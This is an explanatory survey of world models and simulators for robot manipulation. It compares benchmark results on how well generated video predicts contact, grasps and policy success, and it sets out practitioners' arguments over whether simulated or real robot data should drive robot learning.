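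In the robot-arm tasks, which depended on contact, how much a world model helped varied with the agent. A vision-language model agent succeeded in 44.5% of 200 episodes alone and in 46.5% with the best world model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A weaker policy improved from 24.0% to 44.7% with a world model. Evidently, a world model can help a poor policy avoid its worst proposals even when the model's predictions are too crude to improve a better policy. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small gains to the difficulty of predicting friction, compliance and other details of contact.

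### Replaying real actions in seven models

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared generated video with real recordings of robots and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Each world model received the first image and the recorded actions, then generated the rest of the video. The main test episodes last about two minutes and contain several attempts, about 40% of which fail. Another 60 episodes show a policy controlling the robot, including its hesitations and corrections.

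The researchers scored three kinds of agreement from 0 to 100. For the physical outcome, a vision-language model looked at the last frame of each attempt and checked statements such as whether the gripper was holding the green cup. For spatial alignment, software matched visual features on the arm and objects and measured how far they were from their real positions. The third score measured how similar the arm and objects looked. The combined score is the average of the three. In a test with 119 people, the scores matched human preferences in 88% to 93% of comparisons.

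The table shows results for AgiBot G2, a two-armed robot, over the first 30 seconds and over full episodes.

| Model | Outcome, 30 s | Outcome, full | Alignment, 30 s | Alignment, full | Combined, 30 s | Combined, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 55.64 | 42.06 | 53.96 | 37.60 | 49.20 | 35.04 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.15 | 38.31 | 57.08 | 29.44 | 49.59 | 30.40 |
| DreamDojo | 53.32 | 37.97 | 53.96 | 18.10 | 50.56 | 27.08 |
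| Cosmos 3 | 53.12 | 33.43 | 67.41 | 25.26 | 53.99 | 26.60 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.54 | 60.26 | 81.40 | 73.49 | 73.86 | 63.33 |

Every model got worse over time. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 had the second-best combined score after 30 seconds but the worst over full episodes, so a short test would have been misleading. GE-Sim 2.0 held up best, with a full-episode score of 96.96 for placing the robot's arms correctly in all camera views at once, but it scored only 60.26 for the physical outcome. For comparison, if each outcome were a single yes-or-no question and 40% of attempts failed, a model that always showed success would get about 60% of outcomes right.

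The two GE-Sim scores come from different measures, so they can't be compared exactly. A fairer comparison applies the same alignment measure to the arm and the objects separately. Over the first 30 seconds, IRASim scored 78.8 for the arm and 29.1 for the objects, and Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 and 45.4. The arm scored higher than the objects for every model, robot and type of recording. Some of this gap may arise because small objects are hard to match between images. But lower scores for objects are also to be expected, because the actions largely determine where the arm goes, whereas an object's motion also depends on contact, weight and friction.

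The alignment and outcome scores can differ widely for the same video. In one generated video, the arm closely followed the real robot's path (alignment score 80.8), but a drawer that the real robot had closed stayed open, so the outcome score was 0. In another, the gripper correctly ended up holding a yellow towel (outcome score 100), but the arm and towel were in the wrong places along the way (alignment score 9.7).

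The ranking of the models is less reliable than these gaps. The researchers work mainly at AgiBot and NVIDIA, and the benchmark includes models from both companies. GE-Sim 2.0's training data also included an earlier AgiBot robot similar to the one in the test. On YAM, a different two-armed robot, GE-Sim 2.0 scored 49.37 for full-episode outcomes, while Cosmos 3 scored 62.85. On the recordings of a policy controlling the robot, IRASim scored higher than GE-Sim 2.0 for outcomes (62.18 against 57.03, a difference within the margin of error) despite far worse alignment.

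The remaining two models, JointControlVideo and OSCAR, were tested only on human hands. Cosmos 3 was also in that test, and none of the three received extra training for it. All three reproduced the appearance of the hands and objects poorly, and the best score for objects was only 15.2.

Including failures in the training data did not solve the problem. About 20% of the attempts in the AgiBot training recordings were failed or clumsy, which should have taught the models that a closed gripper can be empty. That share may have been too small, or the images may not have shown clearly why those attempts failed.

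### Moving one finger at a time

Robot hands are even harder to simulate, because a small movement of one finger can determine whether the hand keeps hold of an object. In *DexWM-Bench*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) made simulated recordings in which only one arm or one finger moves. They gave the same actions to four world models and had a multimodal language model identify which part moved in each generated video.

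| Model | Correct arm | Correct finger | Task success in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Real-WM | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.575 |
| IRASim | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.615 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.590 |
| Cosmos 3 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.410 |

Three of the models almost always moved the correct arm, but none moved the correct finger in more than 30% of the tests. The generated hands often made the coordinated whole-hand movements seen in training. Cosmos 3 did no better than chance even with arms. In one task it moved the right arm when told to move the left, because the right arm always moves first in the training demonstrations. As with an imagined grasp, the model shows what usually happens instead of what the command would cause.

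The last column comes from a test in which another network converted the generated videos into commands and a simulated robot carried them out. Cosmos 3 had the highest image-quality score, 0.538, slightly above the 0.533 of the original recordings, but the lowest task success of these four. FastWAM, a model that does not take robot actions as input, matched the reference frames best on every visual measure but succeeded only 31.5% of the time. It also predicted the paths of objects best, so its images contained some physical information, but not enough for the other network to recover the right commands.

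In a small test on a real two-armed robot, the models ranked differently than they had in simulation. Commands from real demonstrations succeeded in 10 of 10 trials at putting fruit in a box and 9 of 10 at stacking cups. Commands from videos generated by Cosmos 3 succeeded in 5 fruit trials and 6 cup trials; with Ctrl-World, the counts were 4 and 7; and with IRASim, the best of the four models in simulation, they were 3 and 4. Ten trials per task are too few to show which model is better. But all three did worse than the demonstrations, probably because of the generated videos, since the same network produced the commands each time. In one failure, the video did not show the fingers closing, and the real hand rose before it had secured a mango.

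Objects also changed when a hand hid them. In tests with unfamiliar objects, some reappeared looking like the objects from training. This cannot happen in a physics engine, which keeps a record of every object whether or not a camera can see it.

### World models that agree with real robots

The strongest evidence for world models comes from using them to predict success rates. *ProWorld* tested three policies on four real tasks and ran the same policies in its world model, which supplied every image after the first. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across the 12 pairs of policy and task was 0.95, compared with 0.67 for Cosmos 3 and 0.33 for Ctrl-World.

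A correlation of 0.95 from 12 points is strong even after allowing for chance. But because the correlation pools different tasks, a model could score highly by predicting which tasks are hard, even if it couldn't predict which policies are better. ProWorld was also trained on recordings of the same robot and tasks, so the result does not show how well it would perform in a new setting.

To reduce imagined successes, Wang and colleagues added simulated failures to the training data. The correlation barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.95, but the predictions became less optimistic. On their fitted lines, the predicted success rate for a policy that really succeeds 20% of the time would be about 34% without the added failures and 27% with them. For a policy that succeeds 80% of the time, the predictions would be 79% and 76%. The added failures therefore helped most with weak policies, where testers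 most need the model to show mistakes. Remaining problems include objects that change shape and errors that build up over very long rollouts.

World models can also supply training data for real robots. *BWM* added 40 generated trajectories to 50 real ones for each of six tasks. The resulting policies succeeded in 71% of real trials on average, compared with 51% for policies trained on the real trajectories alone. Adding data from Ctrl-World, Cosmos-Predict 2.5 (an earlier NVIDIA model) or WorldGym instead gave success rates between 47% and 53%, so generated data does not always help. The comparison did not test adding 40 more real trajectories.

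In *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, Wang, Chou and colleagues (2026) trained policies on generated data alone. Their 3D World Simulator predicts a three-dimensional scene instead of video frames. Depth cameras supply a cloud of coloured points, which an encoder compresses into a coarse grid of cells. A network predicts the next grid from the previous ones and the robot's action, and a decoder turns that grid into coloured blobs, as in Gaussian splatting. All camera views come from the same blobs, so an object's position is consistent between the wrist camera and the fixed camera. The model also predicts the readings of touch sensors on the fingertips.

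The researchers collected 100 real demonstrations and 100 in the simulator for each of three tasks: assembling parts, folding cloth and pushing a T-shaped block. They trained four types of policy on each set and ran them on the real robot. Average success was similar for the two sources. In the assembly task, policies trained on generated images and touch did much better than policies trained on real images without touch, which suggests that the predicted touch readings were useful.

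This is direct evidence that a learned simulator can be good enough to train a policy for contact, including contact with cloth. The simulator still needed real data for training, about 200 episodes per task, twice as many as the demonstrations it was compared with. Its advantage is that developers can reuse those episodes to produce new demonstrations, camera angles and tests. The model is also limited to the range of its training data. On the project page, Wang and colleagues warn users of an online demo that "the cloth will look strange" if they move the arms outside that range.

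Differences between the tests make the good and bad results easier to reconcile. ProWorld, BWM and the 3D World Simulator were all trained on data from the robot and tasks used to test them. The models in *WorldOracle* were also trained on AgiBot recordings, but they had to reproduce each attempt exactly, for up to two minutes, without a policy to correct the course. A model can misplace individual objects and still predict roughly how often a policy will succeed, just as a reconstructed scene can rank policies correctly while getting their scores wrong.

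### Letting an engine compute the contact

NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Sim-Transfer is a hybrid, like the simulator in the *EmbodieDreamer* study: a physics engine computes the motion and a neural network makes the rendered images realistic. If $s_t$ is the state in the engine, $R$ its renderer and $G$ the network, one step is

$$s_{t+1}=T_{\text{engine}}(s_t,a_t),\qquad o_{t+1}=G\big(R(s_{t+1})\big).$$

The network has no influence on $s_{t+1}$, so it cannot turn a missed grasp into a lift in the engine's record. If the gripper closes on nothing, the object stays on the table, and the engine's state shows this without anyone inspecting a video. The network can still draw the scene incorrectly. If it fills a 5 mm gap between finger and mug, the policy sees a grip that does not exist in the engine. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the network outlines or depth images to follow, and can check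 its images against the engine's known object positions.

A hybrid improves only the images, so any error in the engine's friction remains. It also brings back the work of supplying shapes, joints, masses and friction values.

ProWorld combines the two in the opposite order, using an engine to produce training data for a video model. It replayed successful grasps in the GenieSim simulator with the arm slightly out of place and let the simulated contact and gravity determine what happened. It kept a run as a failure only if the object rose less than a set height, which was at most 5 cm. The video model learned from these runs and from real recordings, so it can learn the engine's mistakes, as SuperMimic's network did with walking. The risk is probably small when the gripper misses and the object stays where it was, but it is larger when the object slips slowly out of the fingers, because the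 timing depends on the engine's friction.

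## Practitioners' arguments over simulation and real-robot data

Experiments can compare two simulators on a handful of tasks, but companies building general-purpose robots have to decide now where to get data for hundreds of tasks. Experienced roboticists publicly disagree about this. Their arguments draw on years of working with robots that failed, including unpublished failures. Most of them also build or sell something that would benefit if they were right.

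### Why substitutes might fall short

Real robot data is slow to collect, so researchers often use substitutes, such as simulation, videos of people, or recordings from hand-held grippers. Levine, a professor at UC Berkeley, argued in the essay *Sporks of AGI* (2025) that these substitutes can supplement real robot data but not replace it. He co-founded Physical Intelligence, a company that trains its models mainly on data from real robots.

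In his view, behaviour learned from a substitute carries over to the real world only if the model treats the two as the same. A more capable model is better at telling them apart, so less carries over. If simulated mugs have a telltale sheen, for example, a large network can learn one way to push shiny mugs and another to push real ones. Developers can hide such differences from the model, but this also removes information it could have used.

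The co-training experiments with the T-shaped block support only part of this argument. When the physics differed between simulation and reality, hiding the visual differences lowered success. But simulated demonstrations helped even though the policies could distinguish the two.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Levine in September 2025 why robots can't learn in simulators as pilots do. Levine replied that a pilot uses the simulator to prepare to fly a real aircraft, whereas a model trained on mixed data has no such goal and is trained to master all of it, like someone playing a flying game. He added that a system can use synthetic experience to rehearse and to compare possible actions, but cannot learn anything new about the world from it.

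The best reply to critics of simulation is that simulated practice may be most of what a robot needs. A chess program given only the rules can become stronger than any person by playing against itself. A physics engine also contains information, in its equations and measured friction values. One reader of Levine's essay made a similar point about tennis players, who build most of their skill through drills before they face strong opponents. Walking robots support this argument, since many learned almost everything in simulators that engineers had fitted to short recordings. The argument is weaker for tasks like folding a towel in an unfamiliar kitchen, because the engine may not have the right information about how that towel folds.

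Levine's position would be hard to defend if a model trained only in simulation matched one trained on real robots across many unfamiliar manipulation tasks, and continued to do so as both models grew. Another of his readers suggested testing this directly by replacing more and more of the real data with synthetic data and seeing whether performance falls. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R)* (2026) reports complex manipulation learned with no real training data, but it gives no success rates for those tasks, so it is a weak counterexample.

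Evidence from Levine's company complicates his argument. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), its researchers treated videos of people as data from another kind of robot. They tracked the hands in three dimensions and trained the model to predict their paths, with no explicit step to align people with robots. They report that the ability to learn from such video emerges with scale. This fits what Levine told Patel, that a model well grounded in real data becomes better at using other sources, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that substitutes lose their value as models improve.

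### What real data has achieved

About a year before the company began, Levine and his colleagues asked 33 other laboratories for their robot data and trained one model on all of it. Several of the laboratories then compared the model with their own systems. Levine told Heater (2026), in *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, that the model's success rate was 50% better on average.

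Physical Intelligence later worked with Weave, a company whose robots fold laundry. Adding Weave's data to the model's initial training reduced missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by 50%.

Roboticist Benjie Holson proposed 15 household tasks as a public test for robots in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* and expected them to take years. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months.

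In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence further trained its existing robot model on each task, in most cases with less than nine hours of new data. The resulting policies succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and completed 72% of the work. The researchers also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model with no earlier robot training, which never succeeded and completed only 9% of the work.

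These results show that broad experience with real robots is valuable, but they leave open whether simulated training would have worked as well. The comparison removed the robot training instead of replacing it with an equal amount of simulated training. The Weave result has the same limit, because nobody tested whether simulated laundry would have reduced the missed grasps as much.

### The argument from touch

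Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that most humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data. He has built robots for decades, and one of his former companies sold thousands of humanoids with arms but no legs. He isn't a neutral observer, though, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and he complains that investors ask why it doesn't make humanoids.

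Brooks mainly criticizes Figure and Tesla, which train humanoids on videos of people using their hands. Video does not record what the hands feel. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

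The experiment is good evidence that touch makes people faster and more reliable, but the participant did light the match. She could still feel forces elsewhere in her hand and had a lifetime of practice with touch, so the experiment does not show what a machine could learn from cameras alone.

Brooks also argues that systems said to learn from raw data have always relied on more human design than their supporters suggest. Speech-recognition engineers cut sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands before the network receives it. Image networks apply the same pattern detectors across the whole picture, and language models receive text already divided into word fragments. Engineers could make these design choices partly because people had long experience of storing and transmitting speech, pictures and writing, but there is no comparable technology for storing and transmitting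 touch.

Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) takes the opposing view that general methods with more computing power eventually beat structures that people design. Even if Sutton is right, a network can't learn from forces that nobody recorded. The RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, notes that people who steer robots remotely often have no force feedback either. One alternative, from a group at MIT, attaches a robot hand to a glove, about 10 cm from the wearer's own hand. The wearer feels forces at the joints while sensors on the robot hand record touch.

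Brooks's argument favours improving a simulator's physics over its rendering. A physics engine computes a force at every contact, so it could generate the missing force recordings, within the limits of simulated touch. Sharper images would still contain no force readings. The FORGE assembly trials partly support his argument, because force readings made a large difference with a threaded nut but little with a peg.

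### Whether robots have proved Brooks wrong

A camera-only robot that handled matches and similar objects at human speed, in many unfamiliar homes, would be strong evidence against Brooks's view. Brooks cited his colleague Holson's tasks as things that any eight-year-old can do and humanoids would have to match, so they offer a partial test. Physical Intelligence's robots used a key and spread peanut butter with two-fingered grippers. Levine told Heater that the company's model takes in camera images and outputs motor commands, and he did not mention touch sensors.

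The result is evidence against the view that useful manipulation must wait for artificial skin. It is much weaker evidence against Brooks's claim about human-level dexterity, because the policies failed almost half the time. The robot also couldn't turn a dress shirt's sleeve the right way out, since its gripper was too wide to fit inside. It peeled an orange only with a tool, although Holson had ruled tools out and described the task as "high force yet high precision fingertip actions". The company trained on robot data, so the result does not test Brooks's criticism of learning from videos of people.

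In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) repeats that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though he allows that it may improve markedly. He remains confident that companies are collecting the wrong data and learning the wrong thing, but is less sure of his suggestion that learning itself may be the wrong approach. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, he still expects dexterous hands to become generally available no earlier than 2030 and does not discuss the Physical Intelligence result.

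Levine hasn't changed his mind either. By May 2026 he felt "a bit vindicated", he told Heater, because the industry had begun to take large-scale real data collection seriously. His view predates the company. In a podcast interview with Imbue (2023), he argued that autonomous robots should gather data more cheaply and on a much larger scale than people can.

He now sees judgement as a growing bottleneck. In one kitchen test, a robot dropped a clean plate on the floor, picked it up and put it away without washing it again. Better contact physics or a sense of touch would not have corrected that error of judgement.

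### The case for simulation at scale

Supporters of simulation point first to the shortage of training data. MIT's *Can robots learn from machine dreams?*, an article about a system that combines a physics engine with generated images, says that demand for good training data far exceeds what people can supply by hand. Goldberg (2025), a sceptic about simulation, gives the best-known estimate of the shortage in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*. He calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of data.

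Goldberg agrees that simulation works well for robots that walk or fly. For manipulation, he says, tiny errors in contact, deformation and friction produce data that "looks realistic but is physically inaccurate", and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. He prefers to put robots to work using conventional engineering and let them collect data on the job. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, does this with package sorting.

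Even companies that sell rendering accept part of his criticism. Unreal Engine's *UE5 is becoming the platform of choice for robotics simulation* (2026) calls photorealism a technical requirement but says that it does not close the sim-to-real gap by itself. According to the article, errors in contact or motors cause failure in many manipulation and walking tasks long before visual differences do. The company's main strength is graphics, but the article also promotes physics software that works with its engine. In the article, Kenneth Bodin, who runs the physics-simulation company Algoryx, warns that AI "will learn the wrong behaviors" from a simulator that misrepresents how a machine interacts with the world.

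NVIDIA has perhaps the strongest commercial interest in simulation, since it sells both the software and the processors. Its researchers still combined synthetic data with real robot data and human videos to train the humanoid model described in *GR00T N1* (2025).

Soft objects are harder to simulate. *Fifty Failures a Day*, a newsletter essay from July 2026, argues that no engine yet simulates fabric, food or cardboard faithfully, and that some companies are responding by building robot hands that can feel contact. If robots need to handle such objects in every home, more hours of the same inaccurate simulation may add little. The case for scale would weaken further if more simulated data stopped improving policies while more real data still helped. The pushing experiments hinted at this, since doubling the data from the real-world stand-in helped more than doubling the simulated data.

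### What the data costs

The table compares data collection rates from Goldberg and from studies described in earlier sections. The last column shows how long each project would take to accumulate 100,000 years of experience at its rate.

| Experience | Amount | Collection time | Time to reach 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambi's real package sorting | 22 years | 4 years | 18,000 years |
| Simulated navigation with leg physics | 1.6 years | 7 days | 1,200 years |
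| GR00T N1's simulated demonstrations | 6,500 hours | 11 hours | 170 years |
| Simulated navigation without leg physics | 16 years | 3 days | 51 years |
| OpenAI's simulated block-turning | 100 years | 50 hours | 6 years |

The comparison shows how much more data simulation can produce, and how much detailed physics can reduce that advantage. It doesn't rank the methods, because the projects used different amounts of hardware. But OpenAI's 100 years of experience all covered one task, turning a block in one hand. A language model's training text, which would take a person 100,000 years to read, covers almost every subject, and repeating one task for longer does not provide that variety. Ambi's 22 years of data are similarly narrow, although its robots sorted more than 100 million packages while collecting them.

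No one knows whether robots need 100,000 years of data. After general training, the model learned most of Holson's tasks with less than nine hours of new data each.

Real data could also accumulate much faster. Levine asked Heater to imagine a million working robots. If each recorded eight hours a day, they would collect more than 100,000 years of data in less than four months. Falling hardware prices make this more plausible than it once was. Levine told Patel that his research robot in 2014 cost $400,000, that his first arms at Berkeley cost $30,000, and that Physical Intelligence now pays about $3,000 per arm. Two arms each for a million robots would still cost $6 billion, and Levine guesses that fewer than 100,000 suitable arms exist. Customers would also have to find the robots useful before that many could be deployed.

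If people had to steer the robots throughout, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 877 million hours of labour and cost $17.5 billion at an assumed $20 an hour. Levine compares real data collection to building a house or a bridge, which seems fair for the amounts companies collect now but not for closing the whole gap Goldberg describes.

Simulation needs labour too, especially before training starts. PolaRiS takes less than 20 minutes of labour per scene, partly because it skips measuring mass and friction. ArtVIP's modellers built every jointed object by hand, and ANYmal's engineers spent more than a week tuning a motor model that still failed to transfer. According to Unreal Engine, automatic labels for camera images often become cheaper than human ones after only tens of thousands of images, but they don't make the simulated friction more accurate.

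Once engineers have calibrated a scene, they can run it millions of times with little extra work, whereas every hour of demonstration data requires someone to spend an hour steering a robot. This favours simulation for a walking robot or a factory part that stays the same for years. In homes, where the objects keep changing, developers would have to keep calibrating, and collecting a few hours of real data may take less work.
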